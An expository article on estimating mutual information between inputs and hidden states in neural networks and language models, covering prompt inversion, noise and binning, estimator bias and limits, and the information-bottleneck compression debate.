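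SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and some were random strings. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered every prompt in a test on two larger models with 4-bit weights. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the published SIPIT code on 100 prompts of their own and also recovered all of them exactly. Their own method, which settles on a token only at the end of each search, recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. It failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together.

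These recoveries are weaker evidence for the claim about the last token than they may seem. Each position's state depends directly on the token at that position, so the algorithm only has to identify one new token at a time. Recovering a whole prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

### A number that describes the inputs

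Suppose, then, that the prompts in a stream all lead to different last-token states. Anyone who knows the state could in principle work out the prompt, so H(S|X) = 0, and

I(prompt; state) = H(prompt) − H(prompt|state) = H(prompt).

This holds at every layer, because information can't increase with depth and here it doesn't decrease either. It also holds for an untrained model, because the theorem applies to randomly initialised weights. Two models that receive the same stream of prompts get the same score, even if one is a capable assistant and the other outputs gibberish. More varied prompts raise the score without any change to the model.

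Measuring information about a particular feature doesn't help either. If the prompt determines a feature F, then so does the state, and I(F; state) = H(F). For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, so if each prompt contains such a product, the state carries full information about both primes, even in a model with random weights that can't factor anything. For a feature that the prompt only hints at, such as the writer's age, the state carries exactly as much information as the prompt.

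In exact arithmetic, looking at fewer units probably wouldn't help either. The difference between one activation's values on two prompts is also an analytic function of the weights, so a similar argument suggests that a single activation would almost surely identify the whole prompt. Each of n units would then have entropy H(S), and the total correlation of the stimulus and the units would be n × H(S), which depends only on the prompts and the number of units. On a real computer, however, a 16-bit activation can take at most 65,536 values, so it carries at most 16 bits of information.

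The score is still correct, because the hidden states depend completely on the prompt. But mutual information is useful for a noisy neuron because it can fall anywhere between zero and H(S), depending on how reliably the neuron responds. For a deterministic transformer, it is almost always at the maximum, so it can't distinguish strong dependence from weak.

### Adding noise or bins

The usual fix is to ignore small differences between states, either by sorting activations into bins, as Strong and colleagues did with spike times, or by adding random noise to the activations and measuring the information in the result. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev and colleagues, 2019) treats binning as a way of adding noise. Either way, the measurement has a resolution, and two states that differ by less than that count as the same.

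A neuron's jitter limits how much information narrower bins can add. A deterministic network has no jitter, so the information keeps growing as the bins narrow until it reaches H(S), or without limit if the inputs are continuous.

The simplest case to work out is a unit whose activation X varies across inputs with a Gaussian distribution. Add independent Gaussian noise N. For continuous variables, the formula for mutual information uses differential entropy, written h, which replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral. A Gaussian with variance v has h = ½ log₂(2πe v). The noisy activation has variance σ²_X + σ²_N, and once the input is fixed only the noise varies, so

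I(S; X+N) = h(X+N) − h(N) = ½ log₂(1 + σ²_X/σ²_N).

The signal-to-noise ratio is σ²_X/σ²_N. A unit of variance 1 with noise of variance 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so it carries ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.33 bits.

Multiplying the unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because the next layer receives the same weighted inputs as before. For a ReLU unit, multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 scales the activation this way. But the activation's variance is now 100, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10,000, and the information is ½ log₂ 10,001 ≈ 6.64 bits, nearly double its previous value.

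Bins have the same problem. The table compares the unit before and after rescaling, with all values in bits.

| Resolution | Original unit | Activation × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with variance 0.01 | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| Bins 0.1 wide | 5.37 | 8.69 |
| Noise with 10% of the unit's standard deviation | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Without noise, mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, but adding noise of a fixed size makes it do so. Amjad and Geiger therefore recommend adapting the bins or the noise to the spread of the activations, as in the table's last row. This removes the effect of rescaling, but it also gives every Gaussian unit a score of 3.33 bits, a value set by the researcher's choice of 10%. The scores of single units can then differ only because of the shapes of their distributions, while the scores of layers can also differ because of how their units vary together.

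The scale of the states matters in real models as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would blur the first pair together but not the second. The measured information could therefore rise with depth. This wouldn't violate the data processing inequality, because the last layer works from the clean states of earlier layers, not the blurred copies. But readers could easily mistake the rise for later layers depending more on the prompt. Von Strauss found that distances between states grow with depth largely because the activations grow. Relative to the average size of the states, the distance between the closest ones stayed roughly constant.

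With noise, the information depends on the geometry of the states. *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) shows that when the noise is small, the information depends only on the distances between pairs of states. This makes it a property of the model, and it can be useful because it measures how many inputs the model keeps further apart than the chosen resolution.

### Which resolution is justified?

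The easiest resolution to defend is the model's own numerical precision, because the running model can't represent smaller differences. This choice also largely avoids the rescaling problem. Activations are usually stored as floating-point numbers, and the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow with their size, so doubling every activation leaves the number of distinct states the same. But this resolution is so fine that two ordinary prompts hardly ever produce the same state, and the mutual information is back at H(S). The measure is informative mainly for unusual inputs, such as long repetitive prompts, or for models with very coarse activations.

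Noise is also justified if it is part of the network. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this from noise that researchers add only to compute the information. The noise entropy is then a property of the network, and the neuron recipe works again. In the rescaling example, if noise of a fixed size disturbs the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer, the larger activation is more reliable, and 6.64 bits is the right answer.

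Tanner and Ughi (2021), in *Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations*, added noise to every layer of networks with random weights. One set of calculations used an input variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, as in the example above. Their lower bound on the information fell from layer to layer, by an amount that depended on the spread of the random weights. The bound was highest near the setting that earlier work had identified as best for training, on the border between networks that pull similar inputs together and networks that drive them apart. The measure can therefore be informative about a network when noise is present. But another comparison in the paper used a noise variance of 0.00001, which would raise the information in the example unit from 3.33 to 8.30 bits.

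One guide to choosing a resolution is how much noise the network can tolerate. Goldfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits with Gaussian noise added to their units. Without noise, the networks made about 50 errors on average. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 they made 51, with 0.2 they made 86, and with 0.5 about 2,200. The networks with little noise also developed internal representations similar to those of the noiseless one. A resolution of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for these networks, since they can do their task almost as well without finer detail.

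Most language models have no such noise when they run, so a researcher would have to add noise to a trained model's hidden states and record when its outputs change to find a tolerable level. That level may differ between layers, between directions within a layer, and between tasks. For example, noise that leaves a summary intact could ruin a long calculation. Alternatively, a researcher can keep the states exact and restrict the methods for reading them, which is the approach behind usable information. A researcher who uses noise or bins should report results at several resolutions, as Strong and colleagues did for the fly. A dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training depended partly on the choice of bins.

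## How well can mutual information be estimated from samples?

The formulas for mutual information use true probabilities, but a researcher has only a finite number of recorded pairs of inputs and the internal states they produced. The obvious approach, called the plug-in estimate, is to count how often each pair occurs and use these frequencies in place of the probabilities. This estimate is too high on average, and for a large network it can be completely wrong.

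### Why counting gives too much information

Suppose the stimulus is a coin flip and a unit outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability regardless of the flip, so the true information is zero. In four trials, two with heads and two with tails, there is a one in eight chance that the unit shows one value on both heads trials and the other value on both tails trials, which gives a plug-in estimate of 1 bit. Half of the time the match is partial and the estimate is 0.31 bits. The estimate is zero in the remaining three cases out of eight, so its average is 0.28 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so no estimates fall below the true value to offset the high ones.

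More trials reduce the error. A finite sample misses some of a variable's rarer values, so the plug-in estimate of its entropy is too low, by about (R − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for N samples and R possible values. This affects the noise entropy H(X|S) more than the total entropy H(X), because only a fraction of the trials share any one stimulus. Subtracting a noise entropy that is too low leaves an information value that is too high. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give the main part of the error for an experiment with K stimuli:

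bias ≈ [Σ R_s − R − (K − 1)] / (2N ln 2)

R_s is the number of response bins that stimulus s can produce, and R is the number that all the stimuli together can produce. If every stimulus can produce every response, the formula becomes (K − 1)(R − 1)/(2N ln 2). The auditory experiment on mice had 48 tones and 960 trials per session. With 20 response bins, a neuron whose responses did not depend on the tone would appear to carry about 0.67 bits of information about it.

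Panzeri and Treves subtract this bias from the plug-in estimate, but R_s is hard to determine. Counting all the bins subtracts too much if some stimuli never produce some responses, while counting only the occupied bins subtracts too little because more trials might have filled others. They therefore estimate R_s from the pattern of occupied bins. An older correction paired stimuli and responses at random and subtracted the information that remained. Panzeri and Treves object that this shuffling can greatly overestimate the bias because it pairs stimuli with responses they could never produce.

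According to *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007), an experiment that uses the best combination of corrections needs only about as many trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. That is feasible for one neuron with 20 response bins, but not for a layer of 4,096 activations, which has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible responses even if we record each activation only as high or low.

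### When every recorded state is different

Mölter and Goodhill (2020), in *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations*, worked out how the plug-in estimate behaves in such a case. They assume that, for any two stimuli, a large group of neurons responds to neither and fires at random. With 100 such neurons, each active half the time, two recordings match with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Even a million recordings would almost certainly all be different.

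Each recorded state then occurs once, with one stimulus, so it seems to identify that stimulus perfectly. If the 48 tones produced 960 different states, the estimated total entropy would be log₂ 960 ≈ 9.91 bits. Each tone would have 20 different states, giving a noise entropy of log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. The estimated mutual information is the difference, 5.58 bits, which is log₂ 48, the entropy of the stimulus. The estimate would be the same even if the neurons didn't respond to sound at all.

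An injective network also produces a table with a different state for every input, but for such a network H(S) is the correct answer. We can't distinguish the two cases from the table alone, but we can by repeating an input, because the network returns the same state while the noisy neurons produce a new one.

The plug-in estimate can still mislead for an injective network. Suppose someone labels each of 100,000 different prompts by flipping a coin. The hidden states carry no information about the labels, yet the estimate is the full 1 bit, because each state occurs with only one label. The estimate of information about the prompts is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, and would rise to 19.9 bits with a million different prompts. If the prompts are a sample from a much more varied stream, these values measure only the size of the sample.

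### Three families of estimator

Better estimators use the distances between states, which are lists of numbers, instead of treating each state as an unrelated symbol.

Nearest-neighbour estimators use these distances directly. The best known is the KSG estimator, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. For each recorded pair of stimulus and state, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, counting two pairs as close only if both their stimuli and their states are close. It then counts how many pairs have stimuli within that distance, and how many have states within it. If the variables are independent, pairs with similar stimuli usually have different states, so the k-th neighbour is far away and both counts are high. If they are dependent, the counts are low. The estimator converts the average counts into an estimate of the mutual information.

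Nearest-neighbour estimation works well in a few dimensions, but in many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a simple argument for how many samples are needed. If each coordinate has a range A and the probability density has details of size a, the number of samples must be much greater than (A/a)^d, where d is the total number of coordinates. If A is ten times a and there are ten coordinates, that means far more than ten billion samples.

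Variational estimators train a second neural network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. The critic gives each pair a score T(s,x). MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, adjusts the critic to make the following lower bound as large as possible:

I(S;X) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_mismatched[e^T]

E_real is the average over real pairs, and E_mismatched is the average over pairs whose stimulus and state come from separate recordings. The bound equals the mutual information when T is the logarithm of p(s,x)/(p(s)p(x)), plus any constant. The average of e^T is hard to estimate because a few very rare mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate it, and a finite sample will usually miss them. As a result, the estimates vary a lot and can exceed the true value. The SMILE variant limits the scores inside this average, which makes the estimates steadier but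 can still leave them far too high.

InfoNCE sets the critic a multiple-choice test. It takes a batch of B real pairs and, for each stimulus, asks the critic to pick out its own state from all B states in the batch. Its estimate is the average of

ln [ e^T(sᵢ,xᵢ) / ((1/B) Σⱼ e^T(sᵢ,xⱼ)) ]

The numerator is one of the B terms in the sum below it, so the ratio cannot exceed B and the estimate is at most ln B nats. With batches of 128, the limit is 7 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with 8 bits of true information. InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, and SMILE greatly overestimated the information as the sample grew.

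Generative estimators model the probability distributions themselves. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proposes training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X given S. The first model's average prediction loss is an upper bound on H(X), and the second's is an upper bound on H(X|S). The difference between the losses estimates the mutual information, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it, because both losses are upper bounds.

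MINDE, a newer generative method, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It compares a denoiser that has access to S with one that doesn't. The more S reveals about X, the more their outputs differ, and adding up the squared differences over all noise levels gives the mutual information.

These methods have to learn the full distribution of X, including the parts unrelated to S. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested MINDE on pairs of 64-dimensional variables that shared 128 nats, with 100,000 training samples. MINDE recovered about 100 nats when the variables were Gaussian, but only about 50 when they stretched each coordinate to make its distribution uniform, which leaves the true information unchanged. MINDE also works only with data that has some noise added, so it misses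 information that even slight noise destroys. This is a serious drawback for networks without noise, where states that differ only slightly can identify different inputs.

### The log N limit

InfoNCE's ceiling comes from its formula, but McAllester and Stratos proved that every estimator with a certain kind of guarantee has a similar limit. Suppose a method takes N samples and reports a value that is at most the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Then on any distribution, with at least 96% probability, the value it reports is no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (for N of at least 50). The proof constructs an impostor distribution:

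1. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy.
2. Take a distribution with an enormous number of outcomes. Keep the kN² most likely ones, and replace the rest with kN² equally likely outcomes that have the same total probability. This impostor has only 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²) nats.
3. Draw N samples from either distribution. They form about N²/2 pairs, and each replaced outcome had a probability of at most 1/(kN²), as does each replacement. The chance of seeing any of these outcomes twice is therefore only about 1/(2k). Otherwise each appears once or not at all, and the sample gives no sign of which distribution it came from.
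4. The method must report no more than ln(2kN²) for the impostor. It can't tell the two distributions apart, so it will almost always stay below the same limit for the real one. With k around 50, this gives the bound in the theorem.

A million samples can therefore guarantee a lower bound of at most about 47 bits. InfoNCE's estimate could not exceed 19.9 bits, and reaching that limit would require putting all million pairs in a single batch and computing a trillion scores.

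For comparison, a prompt of 20 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 has an entropy of 20 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 339 bits, and an injective network's state carries all of it. The theorem implies that guaranteeing a mutual information of at least 339 bits would take about 10⁵⁰ samples, and InfoNCE would need a batch of about 10¹⁰².

The original MINE paper claimed that far fewer samples were enough. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a mistake in the paper's proof, which applied a standard inequality for averages to the critic's scores instead of to their exponentials.

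The theorem doesn't apply to someone who knows more about the distribution. For example, someone who knows that the tokens are random and the network is injective can calculate the 339 bits without taking any samples. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that offer no guarantee. MINDE's estimate of 100 nats from 100,000 samples is well above the theorem's limit of 28, but such a method can also give estimates this high when they are wrong. Foresti and colleagues found that generative estimators tend to overestimate when samples are few.

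For ordinary prompts to an injective language model, the mutual information equals the entropy of the prompts, so it can be estimated more directly. The average number of bits any good language model needs to encode a prompt is an upper estimate of that entropy.

### When a few dimensions are enough

Small amounts of information, such as the few bits in a prompt's language or topic, are much easier to estimate, as long as the dependence has a simple description, even if the data do not. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables by passing ten pairs of correlated numbers through random neural networks. Their method recovered the true value of 4 bits from 256 samples, fewer than the number of dimensions.

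The protocol works with any of the variational estimators. The researchers train the critic while checking it on held-out data, stop when the held-out estimate peaks, and report the estimate from the training data at that point. They repeat this with critics that compress each variable into more and more numbers, until the estimate stops rising. They also split the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the mutual information from each part. If the average estimate changes in a straight line as the parts get smaller, they extrapolate to an infinite sample, much as Strong and colleagues did for the fly. If it curves, they report failure.

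The protocol's most useful feature may be that it can show when an estimate has failed, because the older neural estimators return a number either way. On pairs of distorted images that shared only the identity of a handwritten digit, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, and the true value was about 3.3 bits. But when the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden dimensions instead of ten, the estimates were too low even with around 100,000 samples, and they were further off with 500 dimensions. A straight line doesn't prove that an estimate is right, since a critic that is too simple can miss the same information at every sample size.

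Foresti and colleagues compared estimators from all three families and found that none was best overall. One set of tests used pairs of images from the same class, so the true mutual information was the entropy of the class label. For photographs, they replaced the pixels with activations from a trained image network, so this test resembles measuring information in hidden states. The table gives the errors when the true value was 2.3 nats (ten equally common classes).

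| Estimator | Digits, 784 raw pixels | Photographs, 16 activations | Photographs, 512 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE (better version) | 0.51 | 0.12 | unstable |

The method that needed the least computation was the most accurate with 16 activations but unusable with 512. Every method that finished did much better on activations than on raw pixels, because the image network had already separated the classes. The ranking also depends on details of the setup. InfoNCE was too slow on the digits because its critic processed every possible pair of images separately, but Abdelaleem and colleagues ran it on similar images with a critic that summarises each image once and then compares the summaries.

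Mutual information can be difficult to estimate even in two dimensions when the variables are strongly related. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, it is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). When ρ differs from 1 by a millionth, this is about 6.6 nats, but an error of another millionth in ρ can change the answer completely. Foresti and colleagues point out that a millionth is roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, and that the estimates in their tests levelled off at similar values of mutual information.

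### Assuming that units vary independently

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, reduce the number of samples needed by assuming that neurons fire independently of one another once the stimulus s is fixed. They then have to estimate only each neuron's firing probability for each stimulus. For 32 stimuli and 1,000 neurons, that is 32,000 numbers instead of 32 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To estimate the mutual information, they draw simulated responses x from this model and average log₂ [p(x|s)/p(x)] over them. The remaining bias grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and they remove most of it by extrapolating from subsets of the data.

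In recordings from the visual cortex of a mouse watching striped patterns at 32 angles, 63 neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about the angle. With 613 neurons, the estimated mutual information was within 1% of its 5-bit maximum. In all four sets of recordings, from the visual cortex, the hippocampus and the retina, the remaining uncertainty fell exponentially as the researchers added neurons. However, the method assumes a form of independence between neurons that, according to earlier theory, produces an exponential fall in any population, so the result is weaker evidence about brains than it may seem.

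The assumption can also inflate the result. Suppose 1,000 copies of the unit that misreads a coin flip one time in ten all make the same errors. Together they carry 0.53 bits, the same as one unit, but treating their errors as independent would give an estimate of almost exactly 1 bit. Li and colleagues found that the correlations their model predicts matched the data well for the striped patterns but poorly for the retina, so the retina estimate is hard to trust. The assumption would need the same check in a language model, where activations vary together across prompts in the same language because they all depend on the rest of the prompt.

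### Testing whether the information is zero

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a state depends on a feature at all. This is easier to determine than how much information they share, and bias need not be a problem. A permutation test computes a measure of dependence for the real pairing of stimuli and recordings, then recomputes it many times, shuffling the stimuli each time. If the variables are independent, the real pairing is equivalent to a random one, so its value has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. This holds for any measure and any number of samples, provided the recordings are independent of one another.

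*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* applies this kind of test to the bursts of spikes that some neurons fire and the slow electrical rhythms around them. The shuffled data still showed some information because of the sampling bias, so a cell counted as informative only if its unshuffled data gave a higher value than any of 100 shuffles. Panzeri and Treves object that shuffling may give the wrong bias when the variables are dependent, but this test only needs the right distribution for when they are independent.

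The choice of measure still matters, because a poor one will miss real dependence. For example, if every recorded state is different, the plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the stimulus both before and after shuffling, so the test cannot detect dependence. A critic's score on held-out data would be a better measure.

The number of samples required depends on how many values the variables can take. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, consider the task of distinguishing zero information from at least ε. If the variables have a and c possible values, with a at least as large as c, the best possible test needs about

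min( a^(3/4) c^(1/4) / ε , a^(2/3) c^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) )

samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a state with a million possible values, a yes-or-no feature and ε = 0.1, this is about 270,000. The test can therefore work before most of the states have appeared even once. For a whole layer the number is still impossibly large, unless the test can use some structure in the states.

Testing whether two variables are related is harder when we also account for a third. In an earlier example, most of the French prompts in a stream were about cooking, so a unit that responded only to French also carried information about the topic. We can test the French and English prompts separately to find out whether the unit responds to the topic itself. This works because language takes only a few values. If the third variable is continuous, such as a score for how formal the prompt is, every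 prompt may have a different value.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no general test of conditional independence exists for continuous variables. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution without conditional dependence, then it also detects any real conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, however much data it has. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two variables that both contain the thirtieth decimal digit of a third, plus separate noise. The two are independent once we know that digit, but anyone who doesn't check it will conclude that they are related and that the third variable is irrelevant. For any real conditional dependence, there is a hidden arrangement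 like this that the test can't distinguish from it.

A usable test therefore has to assume that such arrangements don't occur. Shah and Peters suggest predicting each of the two variables from the third and checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test is valid if both predictions improve fast enough as the sample grows, but it can miss relationships that leave the errors uncorrelated. In a broader group of tests that also rely on such predictions, He and colleagues traced frequent false alarms to inaccurate predictions. For example, if a researcher tests whether a hidden state depends on a prompt's topic after accounting for its formality, a poor model of how formality affects the state can make the topic seem to matter when it doesn't.

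## What have measurements on trained networks and language models shown?

The longest-running dispute about information in neural networks concerns what happens to it during training. It began with the information bottleneck, a 1999 proposal by Tishby and two colleagues about the best way to summarise an input S for predicting a label Y. A good summary X keeps what the input reveals about the label and drops the rest, so it makes

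I(S;X) − β I(X;Y)

as small as possible, where β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for one bit about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, asked whether training moves a network's layers towards summaries of this kind.

### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had 12 binary inputs, five hidden layers that narrowed from ten units to three, and two output units. All 4,096 input patterns were equally likely, so the input entropy H(S) was 12 bits, and each pattern had a yes-or-no label. The hidden units used the tanh function, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into 30 equal bins and computed mutual information from the binned values. They plotted each layer as a point on the "information plane", whose axes are the layer's information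 about the input and its information about the label, and tracked the points through training.

For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. They then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby conjectured that this compression explains why trained networks do well on new data. They attributed the compression to the randomness of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

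But a tanh network almost surely maps all 4,096 input patterns to different states, so the true mutual information between each layer and the input stays at 12 bits throughout training, and only the binned estimate can have fallen.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins that covered the full range of activations, the compression disappeared.

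They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and the activations are sorted into 30 bins, the binned information is about 2.6 bits when w is 0.1, because most activations fall in a few bins near zero. It is 4.9 bits when w is 1, because the activations spread over all the bins. When w is 10, most activations fall in the two end bins, near −1 and 1, and the information drops to 2.0 bits. It approaches 1 bit as w grows further. Weights usually start small and grow in training, so the binned information rises and then falls. The true information is infinite at all of these weights. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs, but its outputs for the other half spread over more bins of a fixed width as w grows, so the binned information only rises.

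Saxe and colleagues also tested the two explanations. Using the whole dataset for each training step, which removes the randomness, produced similar compression. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on new data. In another experiment, where only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part while their total information about the input rose. A rising total can therefore hide a loss of dependence on part of the input.

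In the public review of the paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) list 21 studies of whether networks compress, including the first two. Six found compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

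### Clusters of states

Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the disputed network so that the mutual information could change. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, they began with one tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. The unit adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its output.

The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the four outputs move apart. When they are too far apart for the noise to make any two of them indistinguishable, the information is 2 bits. The three outputs of the first class then approach −1 and merge. The information falls to 1.5 bits when two have merged and to 0.81 bits when all three have. Without noise, it would have stayed at 2 bits once the weight was no longer zero.

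With much more noise, the three outputs can never be told apart, and the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls. The same training run can therefore show compression or no compression, depending on the noise level.

The full network behaved similarly with noise of standard deviation 0.005. In the hidden layer with three units, the information rose until about the 28th pass through the data, then dropped from around the 80th, when the states began to cluster by class. When the researchers kept the weights close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from saturating, the compression almost vanished. This network's accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. In the network that compressed, the error measure on new data started to worsen after about 3,200 passes, while two of the layers were still compressing. This is strong evidence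 that good performance does not require compression, at least on this small task.

Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments on noiseless networks had measured clustering. If the states of different inputs move into the same bins, the binned entropy falls even though the states remain distinct. But a wide layer has so many possible bin combinations that even tight clusters may not register. The researchers tested a network that recognised handwritten digits, using only two bins per unit and 10,000 images. The binned entropy still stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, although most single units in the layer they examined did lose information.

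### Exact values in coarse networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to choose bins by limiting each activation to 256 possible values (8 bits). During training, each layer passed its rounded values to the next, so two states that rounding made identical were also identical to the rest of the network. The researchers could then compute the mutual information exactly by counting states.

Researchers trained 50 networks with tanh and 50 with ReLU on the original 12-bit task. The output layer compressed in both cases. The last hidden layer also compressed in the tanh networks, but no hidden layer did in the ReLU networks. Each side of the dispute was therefore right about the activation function it had studied.

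The researchers also varied the number of bins in ordinary networks. With 30 bins, the estimates for ReLU could show a later layer carrying more information about the label than an earlier one, which is impossible for the true values under the data processing inequality.

A ReLU network that narrowed to two units showed slight compression on handwritten digits but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept all the information about the input, even with 8-bit activations. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore call the exact analysis "a limited tool". Exact values are informative only for networks much smaller and less capable than the ones people use.

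### Soft entropy in language models

Binning every activation would be impractical in a large language model and, as with the digits, would probably put almost every state in a bin of its own. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, therefore used a coarser method, the soft-entropy estimator:

1. Scale each hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
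2. Draw 100 random directions in the same space.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the state and each direction. Convert the 100 cosines into positive weights that add up to 1, with the nearest directions getting the largest weights.
4. Average the weights over all tokens in a sample of text and take the entropy of the 100 averages. The entropy is high if the states point in many different directions and low if they crowd together.
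5. Repeat step 4 for only the states that share a feature, such as the same current token. Do this for every value of the feature, and average the entropies according to how often each value occurs.
6. Subtract the result of step 5 from that of step 4, divide by log 100, and average over the layers. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Step 3 divides each cosine by a small number ε and applies the softmax function, which raises e to each result and scales the 100 values to add up to 1. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosines are tiny. With 5,120 dimensions, as in the largest model in the study, a typical cosine is about 0.014 in size. Conklin and colleagues set ε to about 1/√(2d ln 100) for states with d dimensions, which is 0.0046 here. Dividing by ε turns a typical cosine into an exponent of about 3 in size, which is large enough to give the nearest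 directions most of the weight.

The estimator is equivalent to adding noise by replacing each state with one of the 100 directions, picked at random with the weights as probabilities. Before the division by log 100, it gives exactly the mutual information between the feature and the chosen direction. Apart from sampling error, this can't exceed the state's own information about the feature. It also can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per layer.

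Conklin and colleagues use n-grams, which are short runs of tokens, because most long contexts occur only once in any sample. Otherwise, the most natural feature would be the whole text before a given point. They condition on the current token alone, or on the last two, three or four tokens, and do the same for the text that follows. They call the information about the preceding text "complexity" and the information about the following text "expressivity". They call the ratio of expressivity to complexity "optimality", and treat a ratio of 1 as the best possible compression.

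### Two phases in OLMo2

OLMo2 is a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved during training. Conklin and colleagues ran these copies on 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. In the 7-billion-parameter version, information about both the preceding and the following text rose at first. As the model's prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady, so the ratio of the two moved towards 1. With longer n-grams, both fell in this second phase. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar course.

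The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. In another family, Pythia, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model compresses. Both Pythia models had been trained on only about 7% as much text as OLMo2.

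A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence of optimal compression than it seems. By the data processing inequality, a state cannot carry more information about the following text than about the entire preceding text. This limit does not apply when the "input" is only the current token, because the state also depends on earlier tokens. Sparse sampling can also push the ratio towards 1. If every n-gram occurred only once, conditioning on the n-gram before or after a point would leave the same single state, so the two information values would be equal whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues found that this sparsity caused problems for runs of four tokens, where some estimates crossed the supposed limit. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens reliable.

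### Does a language model forget its input?

These results are compatible with the finding that different prompts lead to different hidden states, because the soft-entropy estimator measures how much states overlap at a chosen resolution, and only for short contexts. It gives nearly the same weights to two states that point in nearly the same direction, even if an exact comparison would tell them apart. Conklin and colleagues say they do not claim to estimate the true entropy of the states.

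The estimator leaves out much of the information that a model's states carry about the current token. Among the trained models compared, the highest complexity for single tokens was 0.15, or about 1 bit per layer. If a model's states are all distinct, each state completely identifies the current token, which usually takes far more than 1 bit.

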